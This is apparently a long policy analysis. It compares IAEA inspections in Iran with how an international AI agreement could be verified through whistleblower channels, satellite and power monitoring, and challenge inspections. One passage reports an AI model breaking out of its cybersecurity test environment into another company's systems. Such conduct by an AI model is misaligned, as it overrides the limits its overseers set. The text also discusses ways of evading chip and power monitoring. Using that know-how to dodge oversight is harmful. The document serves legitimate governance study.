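The Agency had information that the network might have delivered P-2 components as well as drawings. Iran denied this but confirmed that its contractor had bought magnets suitable for the machine. Iran also refused to let the Agency interview the former head of a physics research centre at Lavizan-Shian about equipment that appeared relevant to enrichment. Iran said some of the equipment had been bought for a university laboratory where he was a professor.

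### Where the enriched particles came from

The longer inquiry mostly helped Iran on the question of the HEU particles. The Agency could test Iran's explanation that they had arrived on imported parts. It obtained a list of imported and domestically made components, including the batches Iran blamed for the particles, and in October 2003 it sampled all the major components. If Iran was right, the particles should have matched the types on parts that had never left the supplier's country.

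The IAEA needed the supplier's help to make that comparison. In 2005 another member state, which the press identified as Pakistan, provided centrifuge components for sampling. That September the IAEA concluded that the results tended, on balance, to support a foreign origin for most of the highly enriched uranium. It could not yet explain all the contamination, particularly the low-enriched particles.

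Iran said the network had stored the parts in another country in the mid-1990s, but samples from the place it named contained no trace of nuclear material. This counts slightly against Iran's account, because contaminated parts might well have left some dust behind, but the parts could have been packed, or someone could have cleaned the building in the decade since. In January 2006 the Agency was still looking for the source of the LEU and of "some" of the HEU.

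The Board would probably have been wrong in 2003 to treat the particles as a sign of secret bomb fuel. But the particles' foreign origin did not excuse Iran's failure to report uranium.

### From Vienna to the Security Council

The Board passed four resolutions on Iran in 2004 and another in August 2005 before it made a finding. Its main decisions followed Iran's latest conduct more closely than they followed the evidence of past breaches.

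| Date | What Iran had recently done | What the Board decided |
|---|---|---|
| 26 November 2003 | Admitted much of its past work, accepted an Additional Protocol and suspended enrichment | Deplored the breaches but made no finding |
| 13 March 2004 | Admitted leaving out the P-2 centrifuge | Passed another resolution without a finding |
| 18 September 2004 | Reversed parts of its suspension | Called for a full suspension |
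| 24 September 2005 | Restarted the conversion plant at Esfahan | Found non-compliance but put off the report to the Security Council |
| 4 February 2006 | Broke the seals at Natanz and resumed centrifuge research | Reported Iran to the Security Council |

The European talks account for most of the delay. Britain, France and Germany hoped incentives would persuade Iran to give up enrichment, and in November 2004 Iran agreed to a fuller suspension. When Iran restarted the Esfahan plant in August 2005, the talks collapsed and the three governments joined the United States in seeking a referral.

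According to Kerr, in *IAEA Cites Iran on Safeguards Failures*, they first proposed an immediate report to the Council but met too much resistance. The Board then took the unusual step of voting, and the resolution passed by 22 to 1 with 12 abstentions. Venezuela voted against it, and Russia and China abstained. The *Statement by the Iranian Ministry of Foreign Affairs on IAEA Resolution* (2005) called the split a sign of "the absence of international consensus".

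The resolution based its finding on the breaches "as detailed in" the report of November 2003. The Board therefore had these facts for more than 22 months before it drew the legal conclusion. The resolution also left open when the Board would report to the Security Council, although the statute requires it to do so. A State Department official told Kerr it was an "open legal question" how the Board would settle the timing.

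The Board waited again in November 2005 to give Iran "yet another opportunity" for diplomacy, in the words of the U.S. government's *U.S. Statement to the IAEA Board of Governors on Iran Resolution* (2006). In January 2006 Iran removed the Agency's seals from centrifuge equipment while inspectors watched. On 4 February the Board voted 27 to 3, with 5 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Cuba, Syria and Venezuela voted against. This time Russia and China voted in favour, and the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* says that winning their support was a major reason Western governments accepted the resolution's terms. The IAEA's *Board of Governors Vote Tally* (2006) also lists Brazil, Egypt and India among the supporters.

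### Whether the delay was worth it

Those who defend the delay can point to what inspectors gained from it. Iran acted as if the Additional Protocol were in force, and in November 2005 it let inspectors take samples at Parchin, a military site. Iran shut down the pilot cascade at Natanz in November 2003, and by the end of January 2006 inspectors had not seen uranium fed into it again. After the Board reported Iran to the Council, Iran stopped applying the protocol, much as it had threatened. The delay also gave the Agency time to trace most of the HEU and won over Russia and China, either of which could have vetoed any Council action.

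Critics can answer that Iran gave less than it promised. In 2004 the Board complained that the suspension fell "significantly short" of what the Agency had understood. That summer and autumn, according to the IAEA, Iran fed 22.5 tonnes of uranium concentrate into the plant at Esfahan, so it was learning to make centrifuge feed while the talks went on. Iran had also faced few consequences for leaving out the P-2. Another government with something to hide could conclude that even an incomplete confession just before a deadline would spare it a formal finding.

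The delay also made it easier for Iran to present a finding about old breaches as punishment for lawful work. Iran was entitled to run the Esfahan plant under safeguards, and the Board made its finding only after Iran had restarted the plant.

The delay was easier to justify in November 2003 than a few months later. Iran had just changed course, and a finding of non-compliance might have led it to restrict inspectors' access just when they needed to check its confession. After January 2004 the Board knew that the confession was incomplete. It could have found Iran non-compliant then and postponed the report to the Council, as it did in 2005. Iran might have retaliated by withdrawing some cooperation, but it had its own reasons to continue talks with the Europeans.

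### Inspections in 2025 and 2026

On 12 June 2025 the Board again found Iran in non-compliance, this time because it had failed since 2019 to cooperate fully on undeclared nuclear material and activities at several sites. Israel attacked Iran the next day, starting a 12-day war in which the United States also bombed Iranian nuclear facilities. The IAEA (2025) told its Board that by that November inspectors had returned to many of the facilities that were not attacked, but not to the bombed ones.

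The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, killing the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, and other senior officials. Nuclear facilities were hit again during the war, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. A memorandum in June set out broad terms for ending the war, and Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, expected inspections to go ahead, as Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported.

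Grossi told the Board in November 2026 that the previous quarter's only inspections had been at the Bushehr power plant (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Inspectors would normally check Iran's most sensitive material every month, but the Agency has been unable to verify it since June 2025. Its last figure was 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, which Grossi has said could be enough for ten bombs if Iran chose to build them.

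Inspectors have also never seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in June 2025. They were due to visit on the day the bombing began, and the Agency still does not know exactly where the plant is. In 2002 it had the opposite problem with Natanz, when it knew the coordinates but had no declaration from Iran.

Britain, France, Germany and the United States accused Iran of "stonewalling" at the November meeting. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that they were blaming the victim instead of the aggressor, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), a report by Iran's state broadcaster, Press TV. Iran says it will resume full safeguards when conditions permit but cannot discuss inspections under the threat of further attacks. On 7 December its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said that the IAEA had no inspectors in the country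 and that Iran's leader had not authorised talks, according to Press TV's *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks* (2026).

The United States has offered up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme, and Iran has complained to the Agency about the offer, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). If the offer produces a tip about a hidden site and the Agency learns of it, inspectors can study satellite images and ask other governments what they know, but for now they cannot visit the site or take samples there.

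## Channels through which insiders could report hidden AI work

Dust samples revealed nuclear work at the Kalaye workshop even after Iran had rebuilt it. But training an AI model leaves mainly computer files, which the owner can delete. Satellites can photograph a data centre, but they cannot show what its chips are computing. An agreement to limit AI would therefore depend heavily on reports from people who had worked on a hidden project or supplied it.

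### What different insiders would see

No international agreement yet limits AI in this way, but Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) have drafted one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants governments to halt the development of AI much smarter than people. The draft would ban training a model with more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), a measure of the total calculation used, and require approval and monitoring for training runs above 10²² FLOP. It would also ban anyone from keeping more than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s were worth about $500,000 in 2025. The draft would also restrict research into better training methods and chips. A milder agreement might only require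 governments to declare large data centres and report the results of safety tests.

A violator could break the training limit with fairly modest means. Assuming each H100 performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, which is realistic, 1,000 of them would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 29 days and cost about $31 million at the 2025 price. Sixteen chips would take about five years.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a study of how states could check each other's AI work, lists the employees who would know about each kind of violation. Most of the people below come from that list, but what each would probably miss is a matter of judgement.

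| Insider | Could know | Would often not know |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers and engineers | That a training run was larger than declared, a safety test was faked, or code was written to fool monitoring | What other teams are doing, or the total computing power if managers split up the work |
| Data-centre builders and operators | The address of an undeclared site, its power supply and roughly how many machines it holds | What the machines are computing |
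| Chip brokers and suppliers' staff | Quantities, prices, delivery addresses and front companies | Where the buyer sends the chips next, and why |
| Finance, purchasing and legal staff | Payments and contracts that match no declared project | The technical purpose |
| Officials and senior managers | The order to hide the work, and the reason for it | Whether staff carried out the order, and how |
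| Emigrants | Sites, colleagues and plans at the time they left | Anything that has changed since |

A data-centre electrician, much like a builder at Natanz, would know where the site was but could only guess at its purpose. The cabling could improve that guess. Scher and colleagues note that, with the methods of 2025, training a model needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished one for users. A technician who had installed such fast connections could report something important without knowing any computer science.

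Published lists of contributors roughly show how many people work on a leading model. OpenAI named 287 for GPT-4, Meta 529 for Llama 3 and Google DeepMind 1,254 for Gemini, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. Chinese lists are shorter, with 199 names for DeepSeek-V3 and 177 for Qwen3. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies together have about 5,000 technical staff, and that the main chip and hardware companies have about a million employees. Far fewer people would know that part of the work they contributed to broke a rule.

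### The laws and tools available now

AI insiders already have two reporting channels, one in California and one in the European Union, and the US Congress has considered two more. The terms below come from FindLaw's copy of the Californian statute, the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page, and the texts of the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* and *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2026).

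| Channel and status | People it protects | What they may report | To whom | Remedy or reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees who handle the risk of serious AI incidents; other employees only when they report a breach of the law | Danger from a catastrophic risk; breaches of the act | The state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with power to act | Lawsuit, court order and legal fees; a state fine of up to $10,000 |
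| The EU AI Office's reporting tool, open since November 2025 | People with a professional link to an AI provider | Breaches of the AI Act | The AI Office | Protection against retaliation under the EU's Whistleblower Directive |
| The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a US bill from May 2025 | Current and former employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law involving AI; failure to deal with a "substantial and specific danger"; security gaps that expose advanced AI to theft | Federal regulators, law enforcement, Congress or managers | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages |
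| The Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which the US Senate approved in May 2026 | Almost anyone, including foreigners | Breaches of US export controls | The Commerce Department | 10–30% of any fine collected; reinstatement and double back pay |

SB 53 protects an employee who reports a danger only if the employee reasonably believes that there is a specific danger arising from a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. The risk must also come from an AI helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the Institute for Law & AI, warns that this standard will deter people from reporting, because nobody can calculate the harm from a new technology so exactly. The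 act also leaves out contractors, although AI companies often hire them to test models for safety. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the group the act protects.

Reports of lies have a firmer legal basis. The largest developers must publish their safety procedures and may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risks. The law protects any employee who reports a breach of these duties to the authorities. Such a report is the closest existing equivalent to telling an inspectorate that a state's declaration is false.

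An employee who is punished for reporting also has a reasonable chance in court. Once the employee has shown that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have imposed the same punishment without the report. The $10,000 fine, however, is trivial for a large developer. It is less than 0.002% of annual revenue, since the law counts a developer as large only if its revenue exceeds $500 million a year.

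SB 53 applies only to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 100 times the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. A company could break such a treaty many times without being covered by the Californian law.

The EU tool is open to more people. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies. They can write in any official EU language and attach documents. A secure inbox lets the AI Office ask follow-up questions while the person stays anonymous, which the IAEA could not do with whoever had seen Natanz. Anyone without a professional link to an AI company has to use the general complaints tool, which requires a name and contact details (European Commission, *AI Act Complaints Tool*).

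For its first eight months, the EU tool accepted reports from people the law did not yet protect from retaliation. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025) gave 2 August 2026 as the date when that protection would start. Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* noted the risk to early users and reported that the Commission acknowledged it and stressed the tool's encryption. Encryption hides who sent a message, but an employer may still be able to identify the sender from the contents.

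The American bill would protect people who warn about dangers that are not yet illegal. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) uses a recent incident to explain why this matters. During a cybersecurity test, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who saw the risk beforehand and warned the government, because American protections for private-sector workers mostly cover reports of specific kinds of wrongdoing.

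Congress had not passed the bill by late summer. In June 2026 its sponsors offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. On 16 September the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies wrote to Senate leaders, listing whistleblower protection among measures that still "deserve Congress's attention" (ARI, 2026).

Federal law might also weaken California's whistleblower protections. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House proposal to override state AI laws for three years, and Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that a Senate draft would override them too. The House draft, *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Office of Rep. Obernolte, 2026), has its own section against retaliation. It is unclear whether either draft would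 override SB 53's whistleblower rules, which are part of California's labour code.

The chip bill would instead pay informants. If the Commerce Department collected a $10 million fine because of a tip, the informant could receive between $1 million and $3 million. A shipping clerk in a third country could qualify. The bill excludes individuals on American sanctions and export blacklists, but apparently not ordinary employees of a blacklisted company. The department would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible, and would have to investigate if it was. The Senate passed the bill unanimously, according to a 22 May announcement from the Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026). The bill then went to the House, where a committee had already approved a companion bill in April, according to Congress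 Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025).

The weakness of this reward is that informants receive it only if someone pays a fine. Smugglers often work through front companies abroad, and an informant who exposed one with no assets within American reach would earn nothing, however useful the tip was.

### What has happened to insiders who spoke

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, though he risked losing nearly $2 million in shares. Sayidali and colleagues write that OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* quotes campaigners who cite the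 letter as evidence that insiders fear retaliation.

The letter's thirteen signatories were volunteers, not a representative sample of AI workers, so it shows that some insiders felt silenced but not how many stayed silent or what they knew. It also provides little evidence about what would happen to someone who reported a breach of law, since the signatories were mostly worried about risks that broke no law.

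A later case shows how hard retaliation is to establish. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Neither outsiders nor employees deciding whether to speak up can tell who is right. SB 53's rule on the burden of proof is useful in such cases, but only to someone who has made a report the act protects.

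The best evidence that rewards work comes from finance. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives informants 10–30% of the fines that their tips help it collect. It awarded about $600 million in 2023, which implies that tips contributed to fines of at least $2 billion. But most of those informants risked their careers, while an informant on a secret state project might risk prison, which even a large share of a fine is unlikely to make up for.

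### Reporting a government's own project

All four channels send reports to a national or EU authority, and they mostly concern companies. They would be of little use to an engineer who discovered that her own government was secretly breaking an AI treaty. SB 53 excludes lawful activity by the federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk. The EU AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect only "lawful" acts and only reports to American authorities, so it would not help an employee who passed classified information to a foreign inspector. American civil servants already have some protection when they report dangers, but their reports would also go to the government that was breaking the treaty.

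The chip bill is a partial exception. A Chinese broker could tell the Commerce Department about chips going to a Chinese state laboratory. China would see this as working for a rival power, and the broker could be charged with spying. The department may share such reports with other agencies and foreign police, but the bill does not require it to tell an international body.

An agreement could change informants' legal position by naming an international body to which citizens may report. Each government would have consented to such reporting in advance, as Rotblat wanted for nuclear weapons, so an informant could claim to be upholding a national commitment. A hostile government might still punish informants, but doing so would itself breach the agreement.

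### Whistleblowers in proposed AI agreements

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would protect anyone who in good faith provides credible information about a violation, including suppliers and public officials. It would also protect close associates put at risk by the report and, unlike SB 53, relatives. Informants could report to a new international inspectorate through a confidential channel, anonymously if they wished. Non-disclosure agreements could not prevent a report, and governments could not retaliate by dismissing or prosecuting informants or cancelling their visas. Member states would offer informants and their families asylum, travel documents and a safe route out, though this offer could also attract another fabricator like Curveball.

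Another clause undermines the promise of confidentiality by requiring the inspectorate to give the American and Chinese governments everything it receives. If a Chinese or American engineer reported a project at home, their own government would therefore see the report. The inspectorate would presumably remove the engineer's name, since it would also have a duty to protect informants' identities, but a description of one laboratory's equipment might narrow the possible sources to a handful of people. A better rule would let the inspectorate withhold a report from the government accused in it.

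*Verifying International Agreements on AI* focuses on how an informant could get a message out. A government may watch employees on camera or tamper with their computers, and ordinary encryption doesn't protect against either. The paper proposes a building near the company's offices that the inspectorate would guard. The agreement would require the company to send all relevant employees there regularly, each for the same length of time, so that a visit wouldn't reveal who had talked.

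The visits could also uncover violations that the employee had not noticed. Inspectors would show employees the parts of the company's declaration that concerned their own work. An engineer who remembered using 4,000 chips for a project declared as using 1,000 could say so without knowing that anything was wrong. The study suggests a room layout in which the engineer reads the declaration on a screen that neither the inspector nor the company's representative can see. In case the company sent impostors instead of the real staff, inspectors could check names against published research and ask questions that only a real engineer could answer. Any of the impostors might also reveal the deception.

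Sending everyone is impractical at the largest suppliers, because TSMC, which makes most advanced AI chips, and Amazon's cloud business each employ around 100,000 people. The study proposes concentrating on the most relevant employees and letting the rest report through anonymous internet tools, which may be good enough for people whom nobody is watching closely.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) makes a similar case, recommending asylum guarantees and channels that can withstand intense state surveillance. It rates whistleblower programmes as highly feasible within a year, but that rating concerns how quickly states could set up a programme, not whether informants would use it. The paper also proposes that inspectors interview AI staff on neutral ground, with guarantees for their safety. Scher and colleagues would allow the interviewee's home government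 to oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. Few people would accuse their government with its representative in the room, so neutral ground is the better choice.

All of these proposals combine informants with other methods. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats them as one of six layers of verification, alongside devices that monitor chips, interviews and national intelligence. It describes whistleblower programmes as simple and ready to use, but calls their effectiveness "unclear" because it depends on how many accomplices a violator needs and how loyal they are. Informants would also protect the technical layers, since anyone tampering with a monitoring device would need people to plan and carry out the work, and those people could report it.

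### Secrets, spying charges and false reports

Companies would worry about their trade secrets, with some reason, because an employee who can report a hidden training run can usually also describe how the model works. The study proposes agreeing in advance on what employees may discuss. They could describe a suspected violation and say where to look, but could hand over models, data or code only through a system that keeps the contents confidential. The company could also ask its staff afterwards whether the inspectors had pressed them to go beyond those limits. This safeguard is risky, because a cheating company could use the same conversation to find out who had talked.

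Laws on state secrets would give governments a stronger means of deterring informants. Scher and colleagues' draft forbids criminal action against protected informants and counts mistreating them as a violation of the treaty. A state hiding a training run may well ignore this rule too, but the rule might still help, because other governments may notice an engineer's arrest more easily than the computing. But the state could charge the engineer with fraud or tax evasion, and outsiders would be as unsure of the real reason as they are about the firing at OpenAI.

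Rivals might also send in false reports to damage a competitor or get inspectors into its buildings. Under the chip bill, informants who want a reward must submit their information under penalty of perjury, and they are paid only after a fine. Anyone who knowingly lies loses protection against retaliation, and the department can bar people who repeatedly send reports that are not credible. These rules are weaker against an anonymous rival who wants no reward. Such a rival risks very little, and the department cannot bar someone it cannot identify, so it can only check the report itself.

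### A small team that keeps quiet

The chance that someone reports a violation depends heavily on how many people know about it. Suppose each person has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. With 287 people, the number on GPT-4's list, the chance of at least one report is about 94%. With 20 people it is 18%. If fear lowers each person's chance to 0.1%, the figures fall to 25% and 2%. The per-person chances are invented, and real ones would not be independent, since a government that vets its staff or jails one informant makes everyone less likely to talk.

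A secret project could probably manage with far fewer people than a commercial one. Scher and colleagues quote David Luan, who ran an Amazon AI laboratory, as saying that he would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing budget for a leading model. They expect intelligence agencies to notice large hidden projects, but accept that a few researchers with ordinary hardware could pursue a different approach to AI without being detected. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warned in July 2025 that automation could shrink teams further. The problem is more serious now because AI has since taken over much of the programming at leading companies.

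Support staff could also report a hidden project, since even a tiny team needs someone to buy the chips, connect the power and guard the door. If the team wants to defeat monitoring devices, it may also need specialists in hardware security. One interviewee in the study estimated that the United States has only 100 to 200 of these specialists, counting graduate students. An inspectorate could contact most of them and explain how to report attempts to recruit them.

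The study also raises the possibility of "AI whistleblowers". States could require developers to train any AI system that does engineering work so that it refuses to help with violations and tries to report them. Someone could remove this training, but would then be one more person who might talk. The idea would help most in a large company, where many people would have to know that the safeguard was gone. It would help less against a government with 20 trusted staff, which could have one of them remove the training.

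## Following up a report under an AI agreement

Suppose a group of governments has agreed to declare every large AI data centre to an international inspectorate. An engineer then reports that one member state is running an undeclared site with 50,000 AI chips. The engineer gives the address and says the state has been training a model there since the spring. The inspectorate has three claims to test: that the building is an AI data centre, that it holds about 50,000 chips, and that the state has used them for undeclared training.

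The first two claims would be enough to establish a breach. Iran could spend years building a centrifuge plant before it had to report one, but a duty to declare sites under an AI agreement would apply whatever the owner runs on them. That duty is also easier to check than a rule about use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* explains that inspectors verifying a limit on how many chips a state owns need only look for undeclared chips, and can ignore how the state uses them. The third claim affects how serious the breach is, and it is much harder to test.

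### What the site could do in 191 days

We start with the H100 because most proposals use it as their unit. At about 1.4 kW per chip, including cooling, 50,000 H100s draw about 70 MW. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts 100,000 H100s at about 130 MW, which would make this site 65 MW. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, allows more for cooling, which would make it 81 MW.

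Each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might use 40% of that. At that rate, the whole site performs 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and reaches 10²⁶, the threshold in California's law, in about 58 days. After the press conference, Iran kept the IAEA waiting 191 days for its first visit to Natanz, long enough for three such runs.

Newer chips shorten the time. According to Parshall, a server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips does the work of about 18 H100s and draws about 18 kW with cooling. Chinese chips need more power for the same work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centres, estimated in November 2026 that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of 81,000 H100s and needs 170 MW for the computers alone (*Huawei Horinger*). The Huawei figure in the table adds 30% for cooling and other overheads, the average across the 96 sites that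 Epoch AI covers.

| Chips at the site | Power with cooling | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁶ | Full runs of 10²⁶ in 191 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 H100s | 70 MW | 14 hours | 58 days | 3 |
| 50,000 B200s | 114 MW | 6 hours | 26 days | 7 |
| Huawei chips equal to 50,000 H100s | about 135 MW | 14 hours | 58 days | 3 |

A run at the 10²⁴ limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues takes 14 hours, so no inspectorate could arrive in time to stop it, and inspectors would have to work out afterwards what had happened. Inspectors who arrived within two weeks could still interrupt a run of 10²⁶, even on the newer chips.

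### Checks from outside

The inspectorate should start with checks that do not alert the state. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100s, if nobody is hiding them, but that a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips cannot be ruled out. A general search might therefore miss this site, but checking the single address the engineer gave is much easier.

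Nearly all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat, so analysts would look for cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100s fit into about 2,000 square metres but need large cooling towers or chiller plants. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* lists other signs, such as electrical substations and rows of backup generators. A building of the same size with only lorries and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse.

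Satellite photography is ready to use. Epoch AI's Huawei estimate shows that outsiders can already gauge the size of a Chinese site on this scale, though Epoch AI also drew on the company's disclosures. Such estimates are rough. Epoch AI warns, in a passage quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, that real cooling capacity can be twice or half what its model suggests, so an estimate of 70 MW could mean anything from 35 to 140 MW. The 10 MW limit for reliable detection rests on a single open study, whose software recognised every data centre above that size in its sample and none below it.

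Infrared images could show whether the building is giving off heat, and so whether the machines are on. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rate infrared images separately from ordinary photographs, so it is hard to say how much infrared would add. Neither kind of image shows which chips are inside. An ordinary cloud data centre has much the same cooling, generators and substation, so the images would support the engineer's claim about a data centre far better than the claim about AI.

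Electricity records could narrow the search a little, because an AI site draws power day and night, while most businesses use much less when they close. Utilities already find hidden users this way. BC Hydro, in British Columbia, compared the power entering its lines with the power its customers paid for and, according to Parshall, cut theft by cannabis growers by over 80%. Parshall estimates that those growers used 20 to 40 kW each, roughly a two-thousandth of what this site uses. But cryptocurrency mines and some factories also run around the clock, and the method does not cover a site that generates its own power. A bigger problem is that the records belong to utilities in the accused state. Asking for them would reveal the inspectorate's interest, so this check may have to wait.

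Chip makers and dealers outside the country can be asked more discreetly. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace many of the other 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That is enough for twenty sites of this size, so finding no record of a sale would be only weak evidence against the engineer's report. If a dealer confirmed that it had shipped 50,000 chips to a front company, that would be strong evidence for the report, as China's confirmation of its uranium shipments was in 2003.

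Tracking new chips is practical because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Chips already sold are harder to track. *The Closing Window* (2026) urges governments to locate existing stockpiles early, before advanced hardware becomes too hard to trace, and to require that new chips work only if they can prove their location. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) cites a Reuters report from December 2025 that Nvidia had built location-checking technology, and notes that in March 2026 a US House committee passed the Chip Security Act, which would require such checks on exported chips.

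### The question and the visit

If the outside checks support the report, the inspectorate has to approach the state. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* sets out a series of steps for unclear findings. The first is a request for clarification, ideally through a permanent commission of experts from the member states. The next steps are a focused investigation of the suspect site, more intrusive methods than the agreement normally allows, and, in extreme cases, a demand that the state switch off some or all of its AI computers while inspectors investigate. Requesting clarification needs no new technology, and the state may have an innocent explanation, such as having declared the site under another name.

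The inspectorate should ask how many chips the building holds, who supplied them, when they were first switched on and what they have run, because inspectors can check these details later. Iran's false statements helped the IAEA because they were specific enough to test. The inspectorate can protect the engineer by basing its questions on satellite images, as ElBaradei based his on press reports.

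Asking the state about a report warns it, which matters more here than it did at Natanz. Removing 50,000 chips means dismantling about 6,250 servers, and satellites might detect the lorries, but the state can delete files in minutes. The inspectorate should therefore send an order to preserve all records with its question, and its inspectors should set off at almost the same time. If it took a week for outside checks, then gave the state three days to answer and two more to grant access, inspectors would be inside on day 12. Even with B200s, a run that began on the day of the tip would then be less than half finished.

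Getting states to accept a right to intrusive inspections will be harder than any of the technical work. In *Proving the Negative*, an article for War on the Rocks, Daley (2026) recalls that the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a complete ban on nuclear tests in 1963. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that required intrusive inspections. Researchers mostly agree that an AI agreement needs such a right. Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared included challenge inspections, in which inspectors demand access to a suspect site. Only five included protection for whistleblowers, although inspectors need someone to tell them which sites to visit.

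### What inspectors could establish inside

Counting the hardware is simple. Suppose the state says the building holds only ordinary servers. If even one server in twenty contained AI chips, inspectors who opened 60 at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one such server. They could compare the chips' serial numbers with manufacturers' sales records to learn when and through whom the state got them. This might take a few days, and it would settle whether the state had broken its duty to declare the site.

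Finding out what the chips have been used for is much harder. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), from the institute behind the draft treaty, suggests that data centres keep logs of chip activity and that inspectors re-run a sample of the work on hardware both sides trust. If the results differ, the log is false or incomplete. But the operator of an undeclared site has no reason to keep honest logs, and could have altered them before the inspectors came.

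Chips could produce more trustworthy logs themselves. Lawfare, an American legal and security publication, calls confidential computing, a feature of Nvidia's recent chips that protects data during use, "probably enough to get us started". *Verifying International Agreements on AI* is more cautious, because states may not trust whoever designed or made the chips. It also says a determined state could probably get around both built-in features and external monitors until researchers solve several open problems.

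With external power meters, inspectors don't need to trust the chips. During training, chips calculate heavily and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so their power use rises and falls regularly. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found that a meter on the whole building could detect at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with false alarms 1% of the time. Against the most effective disguise they tested, a day of monitoring caught at least 87% of runs. However, they simulated the data centre, and other work with a similar rhythm can cause false alarms.

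Measurements on real chips are encouraging but small-scale. Gargiulo (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, told training apart from other work with 97% accuracy by measuring the current to one Nvidia H200. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a monitor that first recorded permitted work on one chip and then looked for anything different. It caught all 188 hidden episodes of training, typically within three seconds. But if the operator corrupted the first recording, the monitor could miss training without any sign of failure. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and ordinary use may become more alike.

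Inspectors would find it harder still to determine how much computing took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work a power reading could not rule out on an older Nvidia chip. In the worst case it was 116% of the chip's declared capacity, so the reading alone ruled out almost nothing. With the strictest extra conditions, including re-running the declared work, the figure fell to about 6%, which would be a useful limit at a site whose operator cooperates.

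These meters record only what happens after someone installs them. They could help the inspectorate watch the engineer's site from day 12, if the state were allowed to keep it running, but they could not show what the site did in the spring. The utility's old bills cover the spring, but even hourly readings are much too coarse to show a pattern that repeats every second.

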